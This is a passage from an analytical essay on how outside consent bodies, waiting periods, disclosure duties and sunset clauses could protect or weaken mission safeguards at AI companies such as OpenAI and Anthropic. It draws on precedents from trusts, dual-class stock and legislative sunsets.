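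A rule that gives several parties a veto can work for years without deadlock. Meta set up a Delaware purpose trust to fund and protect the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. The trustees can amend the trust agreement only with Meta's consent (Oversight Board, 2019). Changes to the board's charter need a majority of the trustees, Meta's consent and a majority of the board's members. The parties have amended or restated the trust agreement six times since 2019.

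This example is only mildly encouraging, because decisions about posts seldom cost Meta much money. The arrangement also does not prevent an informal override. Meta cannot revoke the trust, but the agreement does not require anyone to give the trust more money, with one exception concerning liability.

### Consent from outside the company

Four kinds of outside body could approve or refuse an override.

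| Body | What starts a review | What it asks | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general (OpenAI) | The foundation's notice of a planned change, or an inquiry of their own | Whether the change protects the nonprofit's mission, control and assets | At least 21 days' notice in California; Delaware's first review took over a year |
| A court | A request from someone entitled to make it, such as a trustee | Whether the old terms can still serve their purpose | From a few months to more than two years |
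| The UK's regulator of community interest companies | A company's application to change its purposes | Whether a reasonable person might think its activities benefit the community | Usually weeks |
| An independent foundation with a veto share | A proposed sale or a change to protected rules | Whether the change fits principles the foundation must uphold | As long as its board needs, often weeks |

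**Attorneys general.** Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, and OpenAI's mission makes all of humanity its beneficiaries. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review on October 9, 2024, after news of OpenAI's plan to restructure. She closed the review on October 28, 2025 with a statement that her office did not object. She had examined whether the safety mission came first, whether the nonprofit kept control, and whether it was treated fairly, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology.

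The foundation must notify the California attorney general of some later changes, but it does not need the office's consent. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires 21 days' written notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control, a new company mission or a material reduction in its own special rights. The notice counts only if it includes all the material facts. To stop a change, the attorney general must persuade the foundation or go to court.

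A notice requirement can still work much like a veto if the threat of a lawsuit is credible. The foundation can't end the requirement alone, because both parties must agree in writing to end the memorandum. Under the memorandum, the foundation's board also decides whether to give up its special shares, so officials could face a foundation that wants to give up control.

The foundation has a more direct veto over the company, which needs the foundation's written approval to change its public benefit purpose, sell material assets or, with some exceptions, create new shares that vote on directors. The rule on new shares stops managers from diluting the foundation's control by issuing shares to friendly investors. The company's directors must also consider only the mission when they deal with safety and security, which gives a court or an official a fairly definite rule to enforce.

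Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the original restructuring, pointed out that the foundation is not the only party with the right to dismiss the company's directors. It thought that how OpenAI used the new structure might matter more than the legal terms. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, was harsher. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's directors did dismiss Altman in 2023, which is at least a partial counterexample, although they then had to reinstate him. But Weissman was right that state officials can preserve a foundation's powers without making its directors use them.

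**Courts.** Judges can change the terms of a trust when circumstances have defeated its purpose, but they usually refuse if the change would merely improve it. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares for charity in Marin County, one of the richest parts of California. The bequest grew from about $10 million to several hundred million dollars, and in 1984 the San Francisco Foundation asked to spend some of it in poorer nearby counties. The court refused in 1986 because the money could still serve the purpose Buck had chosen, even though it would probably have done more good elsewhere.

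A similar test would suit an AI company's trust whose written terms had become unworkable. It would not let investors remove trustees for honest but costly judgments, which many people would consider an advantage.

Courts can be slow, but they can also move quickly when a deal depends on it. The Barnes Foundation, an art collection in Pennsylvania, asked in 2002 for permission to move to Philadelphia against its founder's instructions, and received it in December 2004. Twitter sued Elon Musk in July 2022 to make him complete his purchase of the company, and Delaware's Court of Chancery scheduled the trial for October.

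An override could require a regulator's approval. British law allows businesses with a social purpose to register as community interest companies, which can change their stated purposes only if a government regulator accepts that the new ones pass the community interest test. The test is easy to pass, since a company need only show that a reasonable person might think its activities benefit the community. An AI developer could argue this of almost any useful product.

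The law forbids some changes even with the regulator's approval, which is a stronger protection. A community interest company can't become an ordinary company. It can stop being a community interest company only by dissolving or becoming another restricted body, such as a charity. The law also reserves its assets for the community's benefit and caps its dividends. An AI company that needs tens of billions of dollars would struggle to raise it on those terms, but lawmakers could copy the approval requirement without the cap.

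A company can give an independent foundation a veto share, whose only important power is to block certain changes. In 2018 the owners of the search engine Ecosia gave the Purpose Foundation a 1% stake with a veto over selling the company or changing its ownership rules. The foundation doesn't run Ecosia or appoint its managers, so it has little reason to interfere with ordinary business.

The news agency Reuters had a similar arrangement. When it sold shares to the public in 1984, it gave trustees a special share to protect its independence, and its rules stopped anyone from owning 15% or more. In 2007 the Canadian company Thomson offered to buy Reuters in a deal that would give the Thomson family about 53% of the combined business. The trustees agreed to an exception within weeks, after the family's holding company promised to support Reuters' principles. They thought a stronger company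 could protect its journalism better, and they may have been right. But the exception allowed the kind of concentrated ownership the share existed to prevent, and an AI company could similarly argue for an exception because it needs money to stay ahead of its rivals.

### Expertise, politics and lobbying

Few judges or state officials can tell whether an AI model is dangerous, but they can hire people who know more. Jennings retained outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and California can charge OpenAI's foundation for the reasonable cost of experts who review major transactions. This expertise has mostly been legal and financial, though, which doesn't qualify anyone to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

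An outside body may not need to answer that question itself. It could ask whether the people seeking an override would profit from it, whether they had seen the guardians' evidence, and whether the proposed change would leave anyone able to protect the mission. Judges regularly handle such questions. This approach doesn't work when the whole dispute is about a technical risk, because the body would then need its own scientists and access to the model.

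The political worry is harder to dismiss. California's memorandum begins with OpenAI's jobs, its contribution to the state's economy and a commitment to keep its headquarters there. Moving the headquarters out of state requires the same 21 days' notice as changing the company's mission. California has a legitimate interest in jobs, but which state OpenAI is in doesn't matter to humanity as a whole.

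An official may refuse a change that would help the beneficiaries because voters dislike it, as may have happened at Hershey. The Pennsylvania attorney general who stopped the trustees from selling the company in 2002 was running for governor at the time, and local voters opposed the sale. Klick and Sitkoff estimated that blocking it destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth and did not help the children the trust exists to serve.

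Political pressure can sometimes help a mission safeguard, because elected officials, unlike investors, answer to people whom a dangerous model might harm. Requiring two offices to agree would reduce the influence of one state's politics. But California's and Delaware's attorneys general belonged to the same party and worked together in 2025, so their decisions were not fully independent.

Companies can lobby outside bodies, and an AI company has far more money to spend on lobbying than a small regulator has to resist it. The potential damage depends on the body's powers. If it can only approve or refuse an override that shareholders have already passed, a company that captures it gains no new power to weaken the safeguard. In the illustration, investors override 64 sound decisions whether they act alone or need the consent of a fully captured body. A body that could remove guardians on its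 own initiative would be a much more attractive target.

Captured or incompetent trustees can lobby too, and might persuade an official that every attempt to remove them is an attack on the mission. The official would face few consequences for refusing an override if the resulting harm were hard to see. Asking the official to publish reasons, or allowing an appeal to a court, would make such refusals harder to defend.

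Anthropic has no reported outside check of this kind. Its trust is not a charity, so attorneys general do not supervise it as they do OpenAI's foundation. The company could still use the trust's terms to give this role to a court, a regulator or an independent foundation, if that body was willing to serve. Investors would then have a possible remedy against reckless trustees, but they would have to convince a body that would not profit if they succeeded.

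## Delays and disclosure duties

A company that doesn't want to give an outside body a veto can still make overriding a safeguard slower and more visible. Delaware law requires little delay or disclosure. A company has to give shareholders only ten days' notice of an ordinary meeting, so unless its charter or trust agreement adds a waiting period, shareholders might propose and win a vote to end a safeguard within a few weeks.

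### How a delay works

A delayed override has five steps. Someone proposes it, the company notifies the voters, a waiting period passes, the voters confirm or reject the proposal, and the change takes effect if confirmed. Suppose some shareholders propose on March 1 to dismiss a trust's trustees. The company sends out the proposal and the trustees' reply by March 15, shareholders vote in September, and the dismissal, if approved, takes effect in October. The trustees keep their powers until then. A stricter version adds a vote at the start, so the same proposal has to win twice.

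The waiting period protects guardians from being removed in a panic. Shareholders who are furious in March because a delayed model has lowered the share price may see things differently in September, when the tests are finished. The wait also protects guardians from a short-lived majority and from a buyer who acquires votes to remove them, since the buyer has to tie up money for longer and other people have time to notice.

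But a delay does little against lasting pressure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a majority produced by panic has a 30% chance of lasting six months, while one produced by a steady financial interest has a 95% chance. A confirming vote after six months would stop 70% of the overrides driven by panic but only 5% of those driven by financial interest.

Some constitutions require two votes with an election between them. Sweden's parliament must pass a constitutional amendment twice in identical words, before and after a general election. Finland's parliament can first approve an amendment by a simple majority, but must approve it again by two thirds of the votes after the next election. The election matters as much as the wait, because the public can replace the legislators who cast the first vote. A company that holds two shareholder votes has no real equivalent to this election. Some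 shares will change hands between the votes, but the new shareholders want much the same thing as the old ones.

Anthropic plans to stagger its directors' three-year terms once its founders' special share disappears, which would create a different kind of delay. KSL describes staggered terms as a structure once popular for stopping hostile takeovers. If ordinary shareholders elected all seven directors, someone who bought every vote would still need two annual elections to replace a majority. The trust will choose four of the seven for as long as it keeps its own special share, so the staggered terms would matter most if that share were gone too.

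### Holding periods

Another approach makes shareholders own their shares for some time before they can act. Under rules the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2020, a shareholder who wants to put a proposal on a company's ballot must have held $25,000 of its shares for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. Since 2014, French law has given double votes to registered shares in listed companies after a shareholder has held them for two years, unless the company opts out.

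In 2004, the hedge fund Perry owned shares in the drug company King, which another drug company, Mylan, had offered to buy at a high price. Perry bought nearly 10% of Mylan so that it could vote for the deal, and hedged those shares with other contracts so that it would lose almost nothing if Mylan overpaid. Requiring shareholders to hold their shares for a year before voting would probably have stopped Perry, because the vote would have been over by then. It would not stop a more patient fund unless the rule also excluded hedged shares.

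Morley and colleagues report a holding condition at Anthropic that applies only to shareholders who want to enforce the trust. They do not say how large a stake these shareholders must hold or for how long, and a blogger who quoted the condition in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* wrote, "I don't know what this means." A buyer with a short-term plan would do more damage through the 85% vote that can end the trust, but nobody has reported a holding period for that vote.

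Holding periods also favor existing shareholders. If Anthropic's holding period were two years, investors who first bought shares in the November 2026 offering could not help enforce the trust until November 2028. Until then, the right would belong to founders, employees and investors from the private funding rounds, some of whom have the most to gain from a pliant trust.

### How long a year is in AI development

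Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Eleven months later, Mowshowitz's list of versions that had disappointed users included Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, so at least three new versions of one model came out in under a year. Version numbers are a rough guide, since some updates are small, but one release every three months seems a fair assumption.

| Wait | Releases in that time | Where a wait of this length exists |
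|---|---|---|
| 10 days | Usually none | Delaware's minimum notice of a shareholder meeting |
| 21 days | Usually none | The OpenAI Foundation's notice to California's attorney general |
| 1 year | 4 | The SEC's shortest holding period for shareholder proposals |
| 4 years | 16 | The normal time between Swedish elections |

A wait that suits a constitution would therefore be far too long for an AI company. A fixed wait may also become longer in effect. If AI progress doubled in speed, a one-year wait would cover as much change as two years do now.

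The length of the safety delays that guardians might impose is a better guide to setting the override's waiting period than the number of releases. In the earlier illustration, guardians blocked a model for six months, and organizing a vote cost the override's holders $2 billion. If the block's cost builds up evenly over the six months, an override that takes three months can save the holders only half of it. At a 25% chance of a rival launch, they would save $1.3 billion, less than the vote costs, so they would leave the block in place. Without the wait, they would save twice as much and override it. At a 75% chance, they would save $3.3 billion even with the three-month wait, so they would go ahead. A wait of a little over four months would deter them even at that chance.

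If the wait before an override takes effect is as long as the guardians' block, the override can't release the delayed product any sooner. Holders who expect more blocks may still want to remove the guardians, but doing so would no longer speed up the release of that one model. A wait of about six months would therefore give a six-month safety test most of the protection that a delay can offer. Extending the wait to a year would mainly keep the guardians in office longer, whether or not they deserved it.

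The harm from a long wait depends on how the guardians have failed. If they are too strict, investors lose money while they wait. If they are captured, they could approve four more models in a year. Investors would have little reason to dismiss captured guardians anyway, so a long wait on an investors' override does not make this problem much worse. But putting the same wait on an override held by a court or regulator would be a serious mistake, because it would delay them when they wanted to stop a dangerous release.

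Guardians could also use the waiting period to entrench themselves, for instance by appointing allies or rewriting the trust's terms. British takeover rules similarly forbid a target company's directors to frustrate a bid without shareholders' approval. A trust agreement could freeze appointments and amendments during the waiting period while letting the trustees keep reviewing models.

If the wait is long, angry people may also avoid the slow route. OpenAI's directors gave in five days after they dismissed Altman. No employee or investor who opposed the dismissal would have chosen a year-long legal procedure over threatening to resign or withhold money.

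### Fast to tighten, slow to loosen

Changes that strengthen a safeguard could take effect immediately, while changes that weaken it could be delayed. British gambling rules already work this way. When a customer lowers their own spending limit, an online betting company must apply the change as soon as it can, but it must wait at least 24 hours before applying an increase. The premise is that people are more likely to regret a decision to risk more.

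The same assumption is reasonable for AI, because a company can release a model later but can't always take one back. Under an asymmetric rule, trustees could demand an extra test immediately, but a vote to remove that power would take six months.

Somebody has to decide which changes count as loosening, which is hard when a revision loosens some commitments and adds others. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy withdrew the promise to pause and added regular risk reports. A company could call such a package an improvement and put all of it into effect at once. It would be safer to start the reports immediately and delay the withdrawal. If the parts can't be separated, the slower timetable should apply to the whole package.

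Some changes that tighten safeguards also deserve suspicion. A rule that makes trustees harder to dismiss strengthens the safeguard on paper, but it would also protect captured trustees. Fast treatment should therefore cover limits on what the company may do and exclude anything that protects the trustees' own positions. Even then, an eccentric board of trustees could ban a harmless product in a day, and shareholders would have to wait months to undo the ban. This is a real drawback, and people who expect AI to cause only ordinary accidents may think it too serious to accept.

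### When the exception becomes the usual route

Almost any waiting period needs an exception for emergencies, and people who don't want to wait will look for one. Finland's parliament can amend the constitution without waiting for an election if five sixths of the votes cast declare the amendment urgent. It did so in 2018 to allow intelligence agencies more access to private communications. A government normally needs opposition votes to reach that threshold, so the shortcut requires broader agreement than the slow route.

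Looser exceptions are used more often. American federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it, but they can skip these steps for "good cause", among other reasons. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) that agencies issued about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules between 2003 and 2010 without a published proposal. Many of those rules were urgent or trivial, but a procedure that agencies skip more than a third of the time is a weak guarantee.

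The cryptocurrency project Beanstalk had a worse experience in April 2022. Its token holders voted on changes, and an emergency procedure let a two-thirds majority enact a proposal after one day. An attacker submitted a proposal, waited a day, borrowed about $1 billion for a few seconds, used it to acquire the necessary votes and approved a transfer of the project's funds. Beanstalk lost about $182 million. The two-thirds requirement gave no protection because the rules counted votes held for only a moment.

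Competition would make an emergency exception especially tempting for an AI company, since a company that is behind can see every rival launch as an emergency. Its charter could say that competition alone never justifies using the exception. It could also limit emergency powers to pausing a release or suspending a single guardian, and leave permanent changes to the slow procedure. If shareholders can both declare the emergency and vote on the override, they can skip the waiting period that is meant to protect the guardians.

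### What a company could disclose

Delay is more useful if people know what is happening in the meantime. "Transparency" can refer to at least four duties, and a company may fulfill one while ignoring the rest.

A lab can publish the override's terms. Anthropic kept its trust agreement private for three years, and loops argued that a company with a public purpose should let the public see who controls it. Rijo lists the trust and founder agreements among the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed with its registration statement on October 26, 2026. Anyone can now read both agreements, but press summaries omit details such as which shares count toward the 85% vote.

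The company has to announce any attempt to use the terms, because people can't learn from the published terms alone that someone is about to use them. If xAI had directly notified shareholders, employees and the press that it was giving up its public benefit status, the change would have been much harder to miss.

A duty to give reasons commits people to an explanation that others can check. It should apply to guardians as well. OpenAI's directors offered almost no evidence when they dismissed Altman, which made it easy for employees to assume the worst of them. A fuller explanation would have been useful either way, because it might have won some employees over or shown that the directors had a weak case.

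Guardians facing dismissal should also be able to publish their dissent, and British company law has a good model for this. Shareholders who want to remove a director must give 28 days' notice, and the director can have a written reply sent to every shareholder and speak at the meeting. A court can stop a director who abuses the right. Ben & Jerry's directors had no comparable right when they disagreed with the company's announcement about Israel in 2021.

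If trustees at an AI company publish their reasons and dissents, an account of why a model is dangerous might help somebody misuse it or reveal trade secrets. The trustees could give the full version to a court or regulator and publish a summary, but the company shouldn't decide what the summary leaves out.

### Existing duties

Since its listing, Anthropic has had to follow public-company disclosure rules. It must send shareholders a proxy statement before asking for their votes, and report the results within four business days. The same deadline applies to reporting a charter amendment that the proxy statement did not cover. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a class of voting shares and may try to influence control must generally disclose the stake and its purpose within five business days. Perry paid a penalty in 2009 for disclosing its Mylan stake too late.

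If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's policies, the rules also require the company to describe the disagreement and file any letter the director wrote about it. But Anthropic's trustees are not company directors, so a trustee who resigned in protest would not trigger this requirement.

Companies may leave out contract terms that they treat as confidential and that are not material to investors. Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, along with several prices. Outsiders can therefore read how shareholders might formally end the trust, but they can't judge how easily financial pressure could override the trustees informally, because they can't work out how long the trustees could delay a model before the company missed a target and put its financing at risk.

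California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", which the law does not define, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The duties to publish and update the framework are already in effect, according to the National Law Review. The law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

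Under SB 53, a company can drop a commitment from its framework immediately and has 30 days to publish its reasons. The law doesn't directly regulate trusts or shareholder votes, but it could affect them because a framework has to cover the internal governance that puts it into practice. For example, if Anthropic's board removed the rule that the trust must approve certain risk reports, the company would probably have to publish a justification.

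Anthropic's charter gives the trust advance notice of certain actions. This is more useful because the trustees have some power to respond, but they may not have time. Under the 2024 charter's five-day notice period, trustees who heard on a Friday about a transfer of half the voting power would have until Wednesday to meet, take advice and persuade or replace several directors.

Anthropic also publishes more about its mission than Delaware requires of a public benefit corporation. It has made its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) public and plans to issue one annually. The report ends with two pages of commentary from the trust, which gives the trustees a regular chance to speak in public. But a company's own report is an awkward place to criticize the company, and a dispute could begin and end between two editions.

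### The Oversight Board trust

Meta's trust for its Oversight Board has been much more open than Anthropic's was. The published Oversight Board agreement sets out who appoints the trustees, who can remove them and what they earn ($200,000 a year before inflation, or $220,000 for the chair). The Oversight Board (2023) also published a set of amendments that lists each change, even the replacement of "Facebook, Inc." with the company's new name, and attaches the full updated text, so readers can compare each version with the last.

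Meta appoints the trustees and can direct any of them to resign without cause, but only during certain periods. Trustees serve a first term of two years and later terms of three. Meta can act in the last six months of any term and in an opening period of each later term. The December 2025 amendment appears to have extended that opening period from six months to twelve, judging by the published text, which runs the old and new numbers together as "sixtwelve (612)". If so, Meta could previously dismiss a trustee during a third of each later term and can now do so during half of it.

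This is an override by the company that the trust is supposed to keep at a distance, and anyone can read about it. But the trustees had to agree to the amendment, and no outsider had a right to object. The agreement also gives the public little right to an explanation. When the trustees restated it in June 2025, the reason they gave was that they considered the changes "necessary or advisable" for the trust's purpose, which repeats the legal test for making an amendment. They owe nobody information about the trust beyond what the agreement or the law requires, and they must normally warn Meta before disclosing any.

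### Who can act on what they learn

| What becomes known | Who can respond | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The terms of Anthropic's trust | Investors and lawmakers | Refuse to buy shares, or change the law |
| A coming shareholder vote at Anthropic | Shareholders | Vote, though the founders can win or block most general votes alone |
| The reasons for changing a safety framework | California's attorney general | Seek penalties for late or misleading statements |
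| A planned transfer of a capable model | Anthropic's trustees | Press or replace the directors they chose |
| An amendment to the Oversight Board trust | Meta and the trustees, who agreed to it | Amend it again |

Securities filings are mainly for shareholders, who are poorly placed to defend a mission. They can sell if they dislike a change, which would cost the founders money. But if a company announces that it has weakened its safeguard, investors may well expect higher profits and buy.

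California's attorney general has no financial interest in the company, but has limited powers under SB 53. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The law does not let the attorney general reverse a change that a company has honestly explained.

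Employees can help the attorney general find out whether a company's explanation is honest. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, SB 53 protects certain employees who report violations or substantial dangers to public safety, including to the attorney general. A covered employee who knew that a company had abandoned a test for commercial reasons could therefore contradict its published justification.

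Publicity worked best at OpenAI, where news of the plan to restructure reached an attorney general who already had authority over the nonprofit and could go to court. Anthropic's trust is not a charity, so similar news about it would reach nobody with that authority. The trust's terms could name an independent enforcer, as Delaware law allows, and require the company to send that person every proposed override, the reasons for it and the trustees' reply. The enforcer would also need enough time to go to court before an override took effect.

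## Sunset reviews and expiry dates

A waiting period helps only after somebody has proposed an override. If a safeguard has stopped working and nobody proposes one, the safeguard stays in force. A sunset addresses this by setting in advance a date when a power ends or when somebody must review it.

Most corporate experience with sunsets comes from dual-class companies, whose founders or other insiders hold shares with extra votes. Some of these companies end the extra votes on a fixed date, and others end them after an event, such as the founder's death or departure. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, accepts extra votes that last seven years or less, according to ISS-Corporate's *Dual Class Share Structures*. In a 2019 post on Columbia Law School's blog, Marc Moore argued for ending the extra votes when the founder's shares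 pass to someone else. Event-based sunsets are much more common than fixed dates. Minerva Analytics, which advises shareholders on voting, found that almost four fifths of 259 American dual-class companies had some kind of sunset, but only 24 had a fixed date.

A fixed date is predictable but arbitrary, since nobody in 2026 knows what AI will be like in 2033. A trigger event can be tied more closely to the reason for the arrangement, but it may never happen, and somebody may be able to hasten or prevent it.

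A company can also require a review without setting an expiry date. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to review their safety frameworks every year, but a framework stays in force if they change nothing.

### What happens if nobody acts

Suppose 60% of voters want to keep a trust, and any decision about it needs 85% of the votes. If the trust continues unless they vote to end it, it survives, because its opponents have only 40%. If it expires unless they vote to renew it, it ends, because its supporters have only 60%.

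More generally, if a decision needs a fraction T of the votes, the default settles the matter whenever support for the safeguard lies between 1 − T and T. That range has a width of

**2T − 1.**

The range of support in which neither side has enough votes, so that the default decides the outcome, is practically zero with a simple majority, 33 percentage points at a two-thirds threshold, and 70 points at 85%. A high threshold protects a safeguard that stays in force unless it is voted out, but lets a small minority end one that expires unless it is renewed.

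For example, the American ban on assault weapons ended without its opponents having to win a vote to repeal it. Congress passed the ban in 1994 with a ten-year limit. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to renew it as part of another bill, but that bill failed, the House of Representatives never voted on renewal, and the ban expired in September.

The default also affects bargaining. Guardians who need a renewal have to please the people who grant it, who can ask for something in return. If the safeguard continues by default, reformers have to build a majority and may have to make concessions themselves. This is a drawback when the guardians are useless or captured.

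### How Anthropic's arrangement would unwind

Anthropic set its founders' special share to expire when certain events occur, but gave the trust's share no end date. The table shows who would hold power as the founders leave, but omits the employees' role in one of the trust's seats.

| Stage | Who elects four directors | Who elects the other three and decides general votes |
|---|---|---|
| All seven founders remain in the holding company | The trust | Any four founders who agree |
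| Three founders remain | The trust | Any two founders who agree |
| Fewer than three have remained for 90 days | The trust | Class A shareholders |
| The trust's share has also gone | Class A shareholders | Class A shareholders |

The founders' power becomes more concentrated before it disappears. Their share keeps 50.1% of the general vote no matter how many of them leave, and Popular AI reports that a majority of the continuing founders decides how to cast it. If only three remain, two of them could outvote every other shareholder.

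Selling shares is unlikely to end the founders' control. According to a September 2026 report in Business Standard, at least three founders would have to keep a minimum number of shares. Lichtenberg says founders can give away 98% of their holdings and still keep control; if so, the minimum must be low. The founders can reportedly also choose to give up control ten years after the offering. Nobody can make them give it up, so three founders who want to keep control could hold it for decades.

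Once the founders' share of the vote ends, Class A shareholders go from holding 49.9% of the general vote to holding all of it. They gain the three seats slowly, because the board then switches to staggered three-year terms. If the company puts one of those seats in each group, shareholders can fill only one a year.

The trust gains influence on the board at the same point, as Mowshowitz expects, because no other group will hold a guaranteed majority of the general vote. But it may also become easier to abolish. If the founders' share counts toward the 85% vote that can end the trust, the founders can block that vote today, and after they leave, only the Class A shareholders could block it.

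If shareholders ended the trust, they would eventually elect the whole board, so responsibility for the mission would rest mainly with directors they had chosen.

### Evidence from founder-controlled companies

Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017) make the best-known argument for expiry dates in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*. They accept that a talented founder may need protection from impatient shareholders when a company first lists. But as the years pass, the founder's skills may fade or the business may change. Sumner Redstone still controlled the media company Viacom in his nineties, while people argued in court about whether he was mentally capable.

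Founders may keep control even when giving it up would make the company more valuable. Suppose a founder owns 5% of a company that would be worth $10 billion more if the founder gave up control. The founder would gain $500 million but might value control more than that, in which case the other shareholders would miss out on $9.5 billion. Founders have less financial reason to give up control as they part with their shares, so the Anthropic founders would have less reason to do so after giving away 80% of their equity, as they have promised.

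Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that extra votes should end after a period such as ten or fifteen years unless shareholders unconnected to the founder extend them. Investors proposed a stricter limit of seven years, with a possible extension of up to seven more. Bernard Sharfman attacked the investors' proposal in *The Undesirability of Mandatory Time-Based Sunsets in Dual Class Share Structures* (2019), arguing that founders and investors had freely agreed to structures without a time limit and that imposing one would harm important companies and their shareholders. His argument is a better defense of founders' shares than of mission safeguards, because the public was never a party to the agreement.

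Several studies have tested whether dual-class structures work less well as companies get older. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, in *The Life Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, compared 714 dual-class companies with 8,700 single-class companies, using stock market listings from 1980 to 2017. On average, the dual-class companies had higher valuations soon after listing, but this advantage shrank over the next six years. A University of Notre Dame summary, *Dual-class firms have higher market valuations near time of IPO* (2018), adds that dual-class companies that started with a discount tended to keep it. This pattern may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Those that mixed young and old companies often found lower valuations for dual-class companies, while those of young or fast-growing companies found higher ones.

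Robert Jackson, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, reached a similar result in *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2018). He examined 157 dual-class companies that had listed in the previous 15 years, 71 with sunsets and 86 without. The two groups had similar valuations for the first two years, but by the seventh year the companies without sunsets had lower valuations. The seventh-year comparison uses fewer companies because those that listed after about 2011 had not yet been public that long.

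Companies that choose sunsets may also have better founders or better lawyers, which would raise their value anyway. *Riding off into the Sunset* tries to correct for this by using founders' cultural traits and their choice of Silicon Valley law firms to predict which structure a company adopts. The method works only if the traits and the law firms affect performance solely through that structure, which is debatable for both. The paper finds that dual-class companies with sunsets did better after listing than both single-class companies and dual-class companies without sunsets. The advantage was largest when control ended on the founder's death, incapacity or departure.

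Anthropic's founder sunset is of this last type, but it is much weaker than usual. A founder's extra votes often end when that founder leaves, whereas at Anthropic five of the seven founders have to leave before the sunset takes effect.

Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, has collected data that seem to favor founder control. Lichtenberg reports Ritter's finding that, among technology companies that have listed in the United States since 1980, those with dual-class stock outperformed similar shares by some 19 percentage points in the three years after listing. Those with a single class did 2.4 points worse than similar shares. Investors have also become used to the structure. In 2025, 41% of all newly listed companies had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. But Ritter's performance figures cover only the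 first three years after listing, when Cremers and colleagues also found an advantage, so the figures do not contradict the evidence of a later decline.

### Why share prices are a poor test

These studies measure whether a structure makes shareholders richer. A mission safeguard is supposed to make them poorer when that prevents greater harm to other people. Suppose trustees delay a model, which costs shareholders $4 billion but prevents $50 billion of damage to people who own no shares. The share price falls, so the trust would look like a failure in a study of valuations. Such a study might also make a captured trust that approved every release look successful.

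Most research on dual-class stock concentrates on conflicts between managers and shareholders. Shill (2023), in *The Social Costs (and Benefits) of Dual-Class Stock*, also considers its effects on society, which are more relevant here. But past returns provide little evidence about disasters that are rare or have never happened, so none of these studies can measure whether a trust has made a catastrophic release less likely.

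Bebchuk and Kastiel's reasoning about control applies to trusts more readily than the figures do, because trustees may also hold on to an office that has stopped being useful. This is a reason for someone other than the trustees to review the trust regularly, but not for shareholders to decide whether it survives.

### What legislative sunsets have achieved

Colorado passed the first general state sunset law in 1976, and about 35 other states followed within five years. Legislators hoped the laws would force agencies to justify their existence or close. About a dozen states later repealed or suspended their laws, partly because reviews took a lot of time and rarely closed an important agency.

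Texas has one of the most thorough sunset review systems. Most agencies there come up for review about every 12 years and close unless the legislature renews them. A permanent staff studies each agency and publishes its findings before legislators vote. In several hundred reviews since the late 1970s, Texas has abolished about 40 agencies outright and merged about 50 others. Most agencies survive, but the legislature usually changes their rules when it renews them. The commission in charge reports that about four fifths of its recommendations become law, though that figure doesn't distinguish major reforms from minor ones.

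The Texas deadline has also given politicians leverage on unrelated issues. In 2017 the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held back a bill to renew the state's medical licensing board to force a special session on other subjects, including which bathrooms transgender people could use. The threat to let the board expire worked because hardly anybody wanted to stop licensing doctors. Legislators renewed the board in the special session.

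Congress's experience with surveillance suggests that a deadline does little without new evidence. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave 16 surveillance provisions an expiry date. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent and set a new date for the other two, one of which the government was using to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress extended that provision several more times while most of the public, and many legislators, did not know about the bulk collection. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed it in 2013, and when the next deadline arrived in 2015, Congress ended it.

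The law on independent counsels is a closer parallel to a mission safeguard. From 1978 it provided for special prosecutors to investigate senior officials, and the attorney general could dismiss these prosecutors only for good cause. The law needed renewal about every five years. It lapsed in 1992, when many Republicans were angry about the long investigation of the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran. Congress revived it in 1994 but let it expire in 1999, after Kenneth Starr's investigation of President Clinton had angered Democrats as well. This can be seen partly as a sunset removing unaccountable guardians and partly as powerful people getting rid of an office that had investigated them.

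These few prominent cases are not a representative sample, and legislatures differ from companies. Still, reviews seem to produce useful changes when someone independent gathers and publishes evidence beforehand. The threat of expiry adds some urgency, but it also gives opponents and opportunists an advantage.

### Expiry for the safeguard or for the override

A company that wants a sunset can put it on the power to override the safeguard, rather than on the safeguard itself.

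| | At first | Later | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset on the safeguard | Guardians are secure | They need a renewal | They weaken when AI may be most dangerous |
| Sunset on the override | Shareholders can correct mistakes | They lose that power | Nobody can correct later mistakes |

Anthropic moved partway toward a sunset on the override in 2023 by making the required shareholder majority increase over time. A full sunset would end the override, say, five years after the trustees gained their full powers.

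Like the rising threshold, this timing is better suited to correcting early design mistakes than to updating terms that slowly become obsolete, so transferring the power would be safer than abolishing it. After five years, shareholders could lose the right to act alone but keep the right to ask a court or another independent body for a change.

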